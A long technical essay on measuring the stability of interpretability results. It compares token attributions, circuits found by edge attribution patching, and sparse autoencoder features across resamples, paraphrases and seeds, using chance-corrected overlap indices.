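Some attribution methods probably favour certain tokens regardless of how the model uses them. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, three gradient-based methods gave roughly 10% of their top-four places to punctuation. The inputs were pairs of sentences that normally ended in full stops, so the researchers think this preference comes from the methods and not from the model. Such a preference would recur in every run and raise the overlap between runs without making the explanation more informative.

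When set sizes vary, chance overlap is simpler to simulate than to calculate with a formula. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) compares the words that help to predict a reader's brain activity with those that help to predict the next word. For each pair of sets, the researchers drew 100 random pairs of the same sizes and averaged their Jaccard indices. The observed overlap was about 1.5 to 2 times the chance level over most of the range. Dehghani and colleagues could have used the same procedure to get a baseline for each prompt.

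### Matching words after a rewording

Every index in the previous sections assumes that all runs choose from the same candidates. When only the model is retrained, as in the DistilBERT experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility*, the text and therefore the columns of the selection matrix stay the same. Rewording the text changes the columns, so the analyst has to decide which old word corresponds to which new one before computing an index.

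Comparing the top word's position before and after a deletion doesn't work, because deleting a word shifts every word after it. Suppose a change deletes two words from a 20-word sentence and the same word is still the most important. Its position stays the same only if both deleted words came after it, which happens a third of the time if the top word is equally likely to be anywhere. A perfectly stable explanation would then have a flip rate of two thirds. Zhang and colleagues define the top word by its position, and if their software followed that definition literally, many of the encoders' flips after deletions would come from shifted positions, not from a change in the top word. The decoders' flip rate of 0.198 is far too low for positions to have been compared this way, unless their top words were usually near the start of the text, which the rule for ties could cause.

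Comparing spellings has its own problems. A typing error turns "poor" into a different word, and a long review contains "the" many times, so two runs can appear to agree on "the" when they selected it in different sentences. It is better to align the two texts first:

| Original | The | acting | is | extremely | poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | The | performances | are | really very | bad |

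If the top two words are "extremely" and "poor" before the change and "very" and "bad" after it, comparing spellings gives a Jaccard index of 0, while comparing aligned units gives 1. The correction for chance then uses five candidates, the number of aligned units. If the second run selects "really" and "very" instead, both belong to the same unit, so that run has selected only one candidate. Nogueira's measure can compare the two runs, but Kuncheva's index can't because it requires sets of equal size.

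Most models split rare words into pieces, so a rewording can change the number of tokens even when the number of words stays the same. In the film review, *def* and *tly* took up two of the six places on one list. Merging them into "deftly" raises the Jaccard index from 0.20 to 0.22 and Nogueira's measure from 0.05 to 0.10 (assuming 20 tokens and 19 words). The analyst also needs a rule for combining the pieces' scores. Adding them suits SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores are shares of a total, but it favours words with many pieces. Leave-one-out needs no such rule if it deletes whole words.

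Merging tokens further, into phrases, raises the chance level again. The study of syntactic spans found that methods agree more on phrases than on tokens, since comparing phrases counts it as agreement when one method selects *un* and another selects *loading* from the same word. But its sentences averaged 24.4 tokens and only 15.3 spans. For lists of four, that difference alone raises the Jaccard index of random lists from about 0.09 to 0.15. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) shows with simulated annotations that the chance level also depends on the length of the phrases.

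Deleting words limits the score a method can reach. If a change removes a fifth of the words, it removes one of the top five on average, and another word takes its place. Even a method that ranked the remaining words exactly as before would have a mean Jaccard index of only about 0.70. The analyst can remove this penalty by dropping the deleted words from both rankings before choosing the top five, and should then report separately how often a top word was deleted.

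Inserted words can be left out in the same way, but this can hide a real change in the explanation. If a rewording adds "supposedly" and the model now relies mainly on that word, the explanation has changed a great deal, even if the old words keep their order. Reporting the share of runs in which an inserted word reaches the top five would make such changes visible.

Some researchers avoid having to align tokens by restricting how the text changes. Hu and colleagues replace words with their closest synonyms, so "This film is just plain horrible" becomes "This movie is just plain terrible" and each word keeps its place. That allows a direct comparison of the attention weights, but it leaves out most of the ways people rephrase things. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) instead scores whole turns of a conversation for their part in an unsafe response, and a turn remains the same candidate when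 its wording changes. The mean Spearman correlation between the scores before and after paraphrasing was still only 0.419, so explanations can be unstable even when the units are trivial to match.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of the three token and prompt studies reports both a raw and a corrected index for the same results. If the researchers kept the score of every word, they could compute both without querying the models again. For each text, they would calculate feature agreement and Kuncheva's index using that text's own number of aligned words, then plot both against length. As a check, they should include a procedure that selects words at random, since its corrected score should stay at 0 for every length.

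If chance were the main reason for BERT's lower overlap on long texts, the raw scores would fall with length and the chance-corrected scores would stay level. Based on the estimates above, both should fall, but the corrected scores should fall by about a quarter less than the raw scores.

But the three datasets differ in more than length. A cleaner test would cut the same film reviews down to their first 20, 50 and 100 words and keep only those for which the model's answer stays the same. The test should have two versions, one that changes a fixed number of words and one that changes a fixed share, because changing one word disturbs a 20-word text much more than a 200-word one. Adding the variable $k$ of *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* would show whether the chance correction still changes the results when $k$ is chosen by that rule.

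## Circuits: few connections chosen from very many

Chance explains much of the overlap between short lists of words but almost none of the overlap between circuits. When two circuits of equal size each contain 2% of a model's edges, Kuncheva's index is at most 0.02 below plain feature agreement, so the choice between them hardly matters. Circuit researchers disagree more about how to compare circuits of different sizes and what a low overlap means.

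### How edge scores become a circuit

Replacing the signal on every edge in turn gives exact scores, but in GPT-2 small it takes about 6.5 million forward passes for 100 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each effect from a gradient instead:

$$S_e \approx (a_e' - a_e)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}.$$

Here $a_e$ is the signal on edge $e$ for the original prompt, $a_e'$ is the signal for the paired prompt, and $M$ measures the behaviour, such as the preference for "are" over "is". A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The analyst averages each edge's score over all the prompts, then selects the edges whose averages have the largest absolute values.

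Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge scores for GPT-2 small and approximated them with EAP. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of its EAP score was often larger than the mean. They conclude that a finite sample is an unreliable basis for finding a stable circuit.

Whether averaging over prompts is enough depends on where the edge stands in the ranking. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves an error of about 10%. This is enough to identify an edge with a very large effect, but not to separate two edges near the cut-off whose scores differ by 1%. The cut-off turns these small errors into different circuits, as it did with the breast cancer genes. An edge can also matter more for some prompts than for others, so the variation in the exact scores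 is not an error.

### Resampled data, new data and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits themselves vary by running EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, on newly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 for the resamples, 0.790 for the new datasets and 0.799 for the paraphrases, averaged over three tasks: completing a span of years, naming the recipient of an object, and making a verb agree with its subject.

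| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Recipient | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Recipient | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Recipient | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
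| Verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The researchers did not paraphrase the verb prompts, so the third average covers only five of the eight rows. On those five rows, the averages for the three conditions are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The gap between resampling and paraphrasing is therefore wider than in the published averages.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with sampling noise while the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes. The comparison with new datasets makes this explanation hard to accept.

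A bootstrap resample has about as much sampling noise as a fresh dataset of the same size, so noise alone should have lowered both scores equally. The conditions must have differed in something else, such as the number or type of prompts. The circuits' errors also suggest this. For Llama-3.2-1B on the recipient task, circuits from the resamples gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, while circuits from the new datasets did so on only 15%.

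### One threshold for 3 edges and for 33

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. In the table, only GPT-2 small on the verb task passes, with a perfect score, and its circuit consists of a single edge. Averaging the gradients differently gave a 21-edge circuit that had about the same error but did not contain this edge. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree.

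For circuits of equal size, a Jaccard index of 0.8 means that two runs share eight-ninths of their edges. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 33 edges, depending on the task and settings. If two runs produce three-edge circuits that differ by one edge, the index for that pair is 0.5. A circuit that alternated between these two versions would pass a threshold of 0.8 only if one version appeared in more than 72% of runs. A 33-edge circuit would pass even if seven of its edges were each chosen from two candidates with equal probability. The proportion of edges that can vary is similar in both cases, but whether the small circuit passes depends entirely on one borderline edge.

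The threshold works worse when size varies between runs. A pair fails whenever one circuit has less than 80% as many edges as the other, even if the smaller lies wholly inside the larger. The settings experiment on the years task shows how much this matters. Méloux and colleagues compared several circuits with a 28-edge reference, for which they had used EAP-IG, summed the scores over prompts, and replaced each signal with an average. The published sizes and Jaccard values determine how many edges each circuit shares with the reference:

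| Settings | Edges | Shared | Jaccard | Highest possible | Share of smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from the paired prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 100% |
| Paired prompt, gradient at two points only | 16 | 13 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 81% |
| Paired prompt, plain EAP | 23 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 65% |
| Separate average for each position | 33 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Paired prompt, median instead of sum | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 30% |
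| Paired prompt, gradients along the activations | 17 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 24% |

The circuit in the top row lies entirely inside the reference circuit, but its score would fall far below the threshold. The row with the median contains the lowest score, 0.086, which Méloux and colleagues describe as almost a disjoint circuit. The difference in size explains part of that score, but seven of the circuit's ten edges are missing from the reference, so most of the disagreement is real.

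A fixed threshold is also easier to meet with a larger dataset, because more prompts reduce the error in each average score. The same method on the same model can go from "unstable" to "stable" just because prompts were added. Results that use the 0.8 rule should therefore include the number of prompts and the size of the circuits.

### Better scores, and templates that use different circuits

Some instability comes from the scoring method, and a better method can reduce it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes replacing EAP-IG's score with *conductance*. Both methods move the input from one prompt to the other in $K$ small steps, but they weight the gradients differently:

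$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

Here $a^k$ is the edge's signal at step $k$ and $g^k$ is the gradient at that step. EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, whereas conductance weights each one by how much the signal changes during that step.

An example from the researchers' proof shows the difference. Over three steps, edge A's signal changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The signal moves most when it has no effect on the output. Conductance gives $1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67$, which is A's true effect. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. Edge B has a true effect of 1, and both methods give it 1, so EAP-IG wrongly ranks A first. (The published EAP-IG scores are three times as large, which doesn't affect the order.)

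The researchers prove that conductance always ranks edges by their true effects when those effects simply add up. The proof doesn't guarantee stability, since a biased score can be perfectly repeatable, and they tested stability separately on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four subsamples of 1,000, found a circuit in each, and compared all six pairs at the same target number of edges. Conductance circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG circuits or about as much, and were about as faithful. Four runs per condition are few, but fixing the target size makes the comparison cleaner than letting each run choose its own.

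Wording still affected the circuits found with conductance. The researchers took 1,000 verb-agreement prompts built from different sentence templates and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups, overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost nothing across groups.

A low average can therefore hide two stable answers, as in the earlier example of a procedure that alternates between two disjoint sets. Méloux and colleagues noticed that the Jaccard values for GPT-2 small sometimes formed more than one cluster. They thought the cause might be several valid circuits, or just a few borderline edges. Scoring each template separately would help decide between these explanations.

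Mixing templates also adds variation when the analyst averages the scores before choosing a circuit. In a bootstrap resample of 100 prompts from two equally common templates, the number from each template typically varies by about five. If an edge matters in only one template, its average score then changes by about 10% just because the mix changed. Resampling within each template prevents this.

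The separation was less sharp on two coding tasks with other models, where circuits for different templates had mean Jaccard indices between 0.21 and 0.45. Each circuit contained about 5% of the edges, so random circuits of the same size would have had a Jaccard index of about 0.03. Many edges were specific to one template, but the templates also shared a sizeable part of the circuit.

### Why a comparison with random circuits reversed

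*Explanation Multiplicity* (not to be confused with Hwang and colleagues' study of SHAP) contains the widest test of analysts' choices. It examines whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. The study combined published options for scoring edges, corrupting prompts, measuring performance and choosing a circuit's size, and applied 15,840 combinations to GPT-2 small on the recipient task. No circuit met the performance requirement in 8,279 of them. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits.

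The median overlap (Jaccard index) between two circuits was 4%, and the mean was 14%. The study's baseline is 0.31%, the overlap between two random circuits of 200 edges, the median size. But only 199 of the circuits had 200 edges, and three in five had either 10 or 10,000. Two random circuits of 10,000 edges overlap by about 18%.

Circuit size also limits the observed overlap. In 47% of the pairs, one circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so their index could not have exceeded 0.04 even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one. This mixture of sizes made a median of 4% almost inevitable. The median for circuits of equal size would be a much better measure of whether analysts find the same edges.

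The study also used a different measure to compare the circuits with random ones that had the same number of edges. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour sits in early, middle or late layers and how widely it is spread. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs of circuits whose claims differ, so a lower rate means more stability. Over all pairs, the flip rate was 0.7316 for the real circuits and 0.6774 for the random ones, so the real circuits look less stable than the random ones.

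Splitting the pairs by size shows what happened. The figures for pairs of different sizes follow from the published results:

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Real circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 21% | 0.2746 | 0.4230 |
| Different sizes | 79% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| All | 100% | 0.7316 | 0.6774 |

Real circuits are clearly more consistent with each other than random ones when the circuits being compared are the same size, but less consistent when their sizes differ. Pairs of different sizes are almost four times as common, so they determine the overall result.

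The random circuits have an advantage because the claims are coarse. A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, so all random circuits of this size yield the same claim, even though two with 1,000 edges share only about 31 of them. About 45% of the circuits are that large. Real circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges concentrate on particular parts of the model and yield three different claims.

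Matching each random circuit to a real one in size was therefore not enough, and circuits also have to be compared only with others of the same size. Even then, an average over all sizes can mislead, because more than half of the same-size pairs consist of two 10-edge circuits. At that size, the flip rate was 0.45 for real circuits and 0.73 for random ones. Real circuits were also more consistent than random ones at every other size up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges they were less consistent, because the random claims were already becoming uniform. An index of the edges themselves would avoid this problem, since random circuits can all touch every component without sharing most of their edges.

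After the correction, with circuit size held fixed and removed from the claim, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were mainly responsible. These results cover one model and one task. The author has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Can different circuits do the same thing?

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words and a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models.

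In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the mean Jaccard index was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. The added edges helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as the condition for which the method had selected them. Differences in edges alone therefore don't show that the model handles rare and common words differently.

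Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. Edges selected in all five did much worse, and in the largest model they retained only 14% of the accuracy. Keeping only the edges common to every condition can therefore remove edges that the circuit needs.

The researchers also checked that their test could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed in six of them that the rules used different parts of the network. The Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, compared with the 0.141 expected from size alone. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Chance overlap is substantial in these small networks, whereas in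 GPT-2 it is negligible.

In the largest Pythia model, the circuits were only partly interchangeable. Circuits extracted from common words got 72% of the answers right on rarer words, while circuits extracted from those rarer words got 80% to 86%. The common-word circuits also had roughly 400 fewer edges, so the difference may again come from size. Comparing circuits of equal size would help settle this.

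*Explanation Multiplicity* raises the objection that the circuits may be functionally interchangeable and answers it with a measure from Bayat Makou and colleagues, which is how often two circuits are both right or both wrong on the same example. Pairs of circuits agreed 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, which means that their accuracies alone would predict almost all of this agreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

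This evidence is weaker than it looks. Accuracy ranged from about 0.51 to 0.95, depending on size. Circuits that are right only half the time may be guessing, in which case their mistakes would be unrelated whatever mechanism the full model uses. At the highest accuracies, mistakes are so rare that kappa has its prevalence problem. The doctors' objection applies here, because two circuits that both give the right answer agree in a meaningful way.

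Another reason for doubt is that Bayat Makou and colleagues found kappa was also near zero for circuits from the same frequency band, even though those circuits worked almost equally well on each other's data. These circuits always came from different draws of the data. If the researchers scored each circuit on its own draw, they were comparing answers to unrelated questions, and kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits did. The same could have happened in *Explanation Multiplicity*, where the random seed chose the prompts. Testing every circuit on the same prompts would rule this out.

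Running a prompt with another prompt's circuit is the more direct test, and the circuit doesn't always transfer. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives an example in which two verb-agreement prompts had circuits of 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.126. On one of the prompts, the full model scored the correct verb form 0.120 higher than the wrong one. With the other prompt's circuit, it scored the wrong form 0.224 higher. This is only one pair, but it is compatible with the copying results, since changing the sentence structure may require a different computation where changing the vocabulary does not.

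### Scoring circuits in practice

Kuncheva's index, computed on circuits of equal size, suits circuits best. The analyst should rank the edges, choose a size at which the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and use that size and a few neighbouring ones in every run. If pruning leaves small differences in size, the analyst can use Nogueira's measure instead.

Circuits of the same size can differ in quality depending on the method used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used a method that removes edges one at a time and checks the output after each removal. In the four larger models, the circuits it found kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy. EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges kept 2% to 15%, partly because EAP-IG ranks edges separately, which can leave them disconnected. This is another reason to report faithfulness alongside stability.

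The null model needs to match the real circuits in size, and preferably in some of their structure. Under uniform selection, all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small are equally likely, but only 78 of them run from one MLP to another or from an MLP to the output. Those 78 include 26 of the 50 edges that appear most often in Méloux and colleagues' circuits for the years task. Two 10-edge circuits drawn at random from the 78 would share 1.3 edges on average, compared with 0.003 under uniform selection from all edges. A method that merely favoured MLPs could therefore look very stable. Drawing the random edges separately for each type of connection would correct for this. Circuits for an unrelated task would be a useful second baseline.

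Finally, the analyst should score each template separately and publish the edge frequencies. In Méloux and colleagues' 330 circuits for the years task, 231 edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%, but only seven appeared in more than 70% and four in more than 80%. Because the settings varied as well as the data, stability selection's bound on false selections does not apply to these frequencies, but they still show which edges recur across different analysts' choices. Separate frequencies for each template are needed because an edge that appears in half of all runs may be a borderline choice in every template, or it may appear every time in one template and never in another.

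## Sparse autoencoder features: no shared list to compare

The Jaccard index, Kuncheva's index and Nogueira's measure all require each column of the selection matrix to represent the same candidate in every run. Circuit edges meet this requirement, since edge 17 of GPT-2 small is the same edge in every search. A model's own neurons also meet it unless someone retrains the model. SAE features meet it only within one trained dictionary, because retraining puts them in an arbitrary new order. Someone must therefore decide which features correspond before any index can compare two dictionaries.

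### Selecting features inside one dictionary

Suppose an analyst has a single SAE and wants to know which features show that a review is negative. One method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the feature activations, and keep, say, the 20 features with the largest coefficients. Another is to rank the features by attribution, the estimated effect on the model's output of removing each one. The analyst can score the stability of either selection with existing methods. They resample the labelled texts, repeat the selection, fill one row of the matrix per resample, and compute Nogueira's measure and the selection frequencies.

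Published work on SAEs seems not to report how consistently a probe selects the same features across bootstrap samples, although measuring this would take little compute. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) offers a template from medical statistics. It studies regressions that predict survival times from predictors chosen by the lasso. For each predictor in the original model, it reports the share of bootstrap samples that select the predictor again. For the whole model, it reports the number of predictors selected in each sample, the Jaccard index, and the share of samples that reproduce the original set exactly. All of these measures can be applied to SAE features, though an exact match will be rare when a probe picks 20 features out of thousands.

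The selection method has to stay fixed across runs, because different methods can each be stable and still disagree with one another. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a probe with an attribution based on removing one feature at a time. The probe used only the last token of each text, so it gave no weight to features that fired only on earlier tokens, even when removing them clearly changed the output. Where the two methods agreed on the sign of an effect, the probe typically overstated its size by a factor of 7.5 to 11.

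The number of candidates $d$ also needs care, because dictionaries often contain *dead* features, which never activate. No probe can select a dead feature, so it doesn't belong in $d$. In one of the settings in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, only 21.4% of the 8,192 features fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. Suppose two resamples each select 20 features from such a dictionary and share ten. The last two rows below use invented counts:

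| Candidates counted | $d$ | Overlap expected by chance | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dictionary | 8,192 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Live features | 1,753 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Features active anywhere in the labelled texts | 100 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Features active at the last token | 40 | 10 | 0 |

Removing the dead features hardly changes the score, because 20 is a tiny share of either total. The number of features active where the method is applied matters more. If only 40 features ever fire at the last token, random selection would produce an overlap of ten out of 20 on average, but an analyst who used $d = 8{,}192$ would report a score of 0.50.

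A simpler selection is the set of features active at one token, which the TopK rule chooses by keeping the $k$ largest values. Its stability depends on the gap between the smallest value kept and the largest value dropped. With $k = 64$, if the 64th largest value is 2.0 and the 65th is 1.9, the set can't change unless some value moves by at least 0.05. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) states that, in general, an intervention on a model leaves the selected set unchanged if it shifts every value by less than half the gap. Reporting the gap alongside the overlap would show whether a changed set reflects a near-tie.

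### Matching features between dictionaries

Comparing two dictionaries is harder. Researchers match features by content, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. This is 1 when two features point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. There are two common rules. *Best match* pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if another feature has already claimed it. *One-to-one matching* gives every feature its own partner and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. For example:

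| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Best match pairs both A and B with X, while one-to-one matching pairs A with X and B with Y. Under best match, the average similarity, which researchers call the *mean maximum cosine*, is 0.85. Under one-to-one matching, the average is 0.60. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, both A and B have a match in the other dictionary under best match, but only A does under one-to-one matching.

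Such conflicts are rare in real dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues applied both rules to the same SAEs, and the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978. Best match is a reasonable default because it is much faster and gives each feature its own score.

The threshold of 0.7 has a weaker basis. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched encoder and decoder directions separately and found that similarities formed two groups, one of close counterparts and one of poor matches, which they call orphans. The average similarity was 0.72 when both matchings chose the same partner and 0.33 when they disagreed. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore near the middle of the upper group instead of in the gap between the groups, and it probably excludes many pairs on which both matchings agree. Gerasimov and colleagues found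 that the share of stable features fell as the threshold rose, while the order of the SAE types stayed the same. The threshold is good enough for comparing methods, but a figure such as "30% shared" is hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported with it.

Chance agreement, at least, is not a concern at a similarity of 0.7. GPT-2 small represents each token with 768 numbers. In a dictionary of 16,384 random directions in that space, the one closest to a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.14.

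### How much two dictionaries share

Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings both pair it with the same feature in the other SAE, and both similarities are at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42%. These percentages are equivalent to feature agreement and correspond to Jaccard indices of 0.18 and 0.27. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

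The limited overlap between SAEs limits how closely an explanation can be reproduced with a new one. Suppose a probe selects 20 features in one Llama SAE and 20 in another. If the selected features are typical, only about six of the first 20 have a counterpart in the second SAE. Even if the probe selects all six counterparts, the Jaccard index is only about 0.18 (6 shared features out of 34), so the analyst should report that ceiling next to the score.

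Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should treat consistency across seeds as a basic test of an SAE, and they report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Their score is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\max_{\text{matchings}}\sum_{(i,j)} |\cos(a_i, a'_j)|,$$

where $F$ is the number of features in each dictionary and $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are decoder directions. An average gives partial credit to poor matches, so 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the features recur. In this case the share happens to be similar, since 83% of the pairs had a similarity above about 0.58.

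Several differences could explain the contrast with 42% on the same model. Song and colleagues used half as many features and a different part of the model, and they ignored the encoder. They also kept the most consistent of the training settings they tried, so 0.80 is a best case. The formula's absolute value is questionable too. It treats opposite directions as a perfect match, but SAE activations are never negative, so a feature and its opposite push the model in contrary directions.

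The two papers also disagree about which SAEs are more stable. Song and colleagues rank TopK SAEs among the most consistent, but Paulo and Belrose found that older SAEs, which use a penalty to keep activations sparse, shared more features than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues' results support Paulo and Belrose. With about 62 features active at a time, 81% of the features in a penalty-based SAE reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for a TopK SAE with 64 active. But the penalty-based SAE explained less of the variance in the model's activity (83% against 89%). Part of the disagreement may arise because Song and colleagues' penalty-based SAE had many features that hardly ever fired, which lowered its average consistency.

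Dictionary size also affects stability. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with only 15 features to classify steps of reasoning, retrained it with five seeds, and found that an average of 14 features (93.3%) matched at 0.7. The effect of size is less consistent for large dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary for layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share of features that almost never reappeared rose from 6% to 47%. The same change for layer 4 of GPT-2 lowered the share from 22% to 9%.

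### The reappearance probability of a feature

A single percentage doesn't show which features recur. Using 96 SAEs for GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues computed a *reappearance probability* $\hat p_i$ for each feature $i$, the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match. The mean was about 0.75, but about half the features were what they call stable, appearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 8% to 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%.

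With 95 comparisons, the standard error of $\hat p_i$ is at most 0.05. Three seeds are too few to distinguish features this precisely. If the test for stability is a match in both other SAEs, a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.75 passes 56% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.5 passes 25% of the time.

Stable features also matter more to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much variance it still explained. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). Together, four unstable features fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature, yet deleting the unstable ones barely reduced the explained variance, while deleting the stable ones reduced it a lot. The results were similar when they fed the damaged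 reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

Unstable features also respond to parts of words more often than stable features do, and to phrases less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%. A typical unstable feature fires on words that start with "Tro", and a typical stable one on phrases such as "no longer".

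The random-weights baseline suggested earlier for tokens and circuits worked as intended for SAE features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many features still received descriptions that predicted well when they would fire, but hardly any reappeared across seeds, so a plausible description isn't enough to show that a feature is stable.

Song and colleagues also found that common features were more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common. But frequency is a poor guide to whether a particular feature is stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tried to predict stability from a single training run, without training several. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, frequency alone identified the stable one 61% of the time. Six statistics together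 did so 87% of the time, and the best single statistic, *crowding*, did so 82% of the time. Crowding is a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

The researchers left out features that had a match in only one of the other two SAEs, which made the task somewhat easier. The predictor worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, its score fell to 77% with rescaled statistics and to 41%, worse than guessing, without rescaling.

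Crowding could have predicted stability simply because a feature in a dense region might find a close match in any dense dictionary. To test this, the researchers rotated the second dictionary at random, which preserves every angle within it but destroys any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7. They also labelled the closest matches "stable", using the same number of labels as before, and crowding predicted these labels no better than chance. This is the best null model so far for comparing dictionaries because it keeps the real clustering of the features instead of assuming that they point in random directions.

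### Dead features and the share that recurs

Inside one dictionary, counting dead features makes a corrected score slightly too high. Between dictionaries it does the opposite, because dead features almost never find a match but still count in the total. The neighbor-crowding study shows how large this effect can be. It trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with 64, 128 or 256 features active at a time. The last column is the stable share divided by the live share:

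| $k$ | Live | Stable, of all features | Stable, of live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | 66% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | 62% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 16% |

The stable share falls by a factor of 19 between $k = 64$ and $k = 256$. The loss of live features accounts for a factor of about 4.5, and lower stability among the live ones accounts for a factor of about 4. Between $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, dead and rarely active features account for more than half of the drop.

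A theorem that Song and colleagues cite may help explain the rest. Two SAEs are guaranteed to find the same features only if no activation vector can be written as two different combinations of $k$ features. This requires every set of $2k$ decoder directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible if $2k$ exceeds the width of the model. Pythia-70M has a width of 512, so 256 is the largest $k$ that can meet this condition. But the theorem guarantees little in practice. For Song and colleagues' toy problem of 16 features with three active, it requires a special set of 940,800 examples, and they trained on 50,000.

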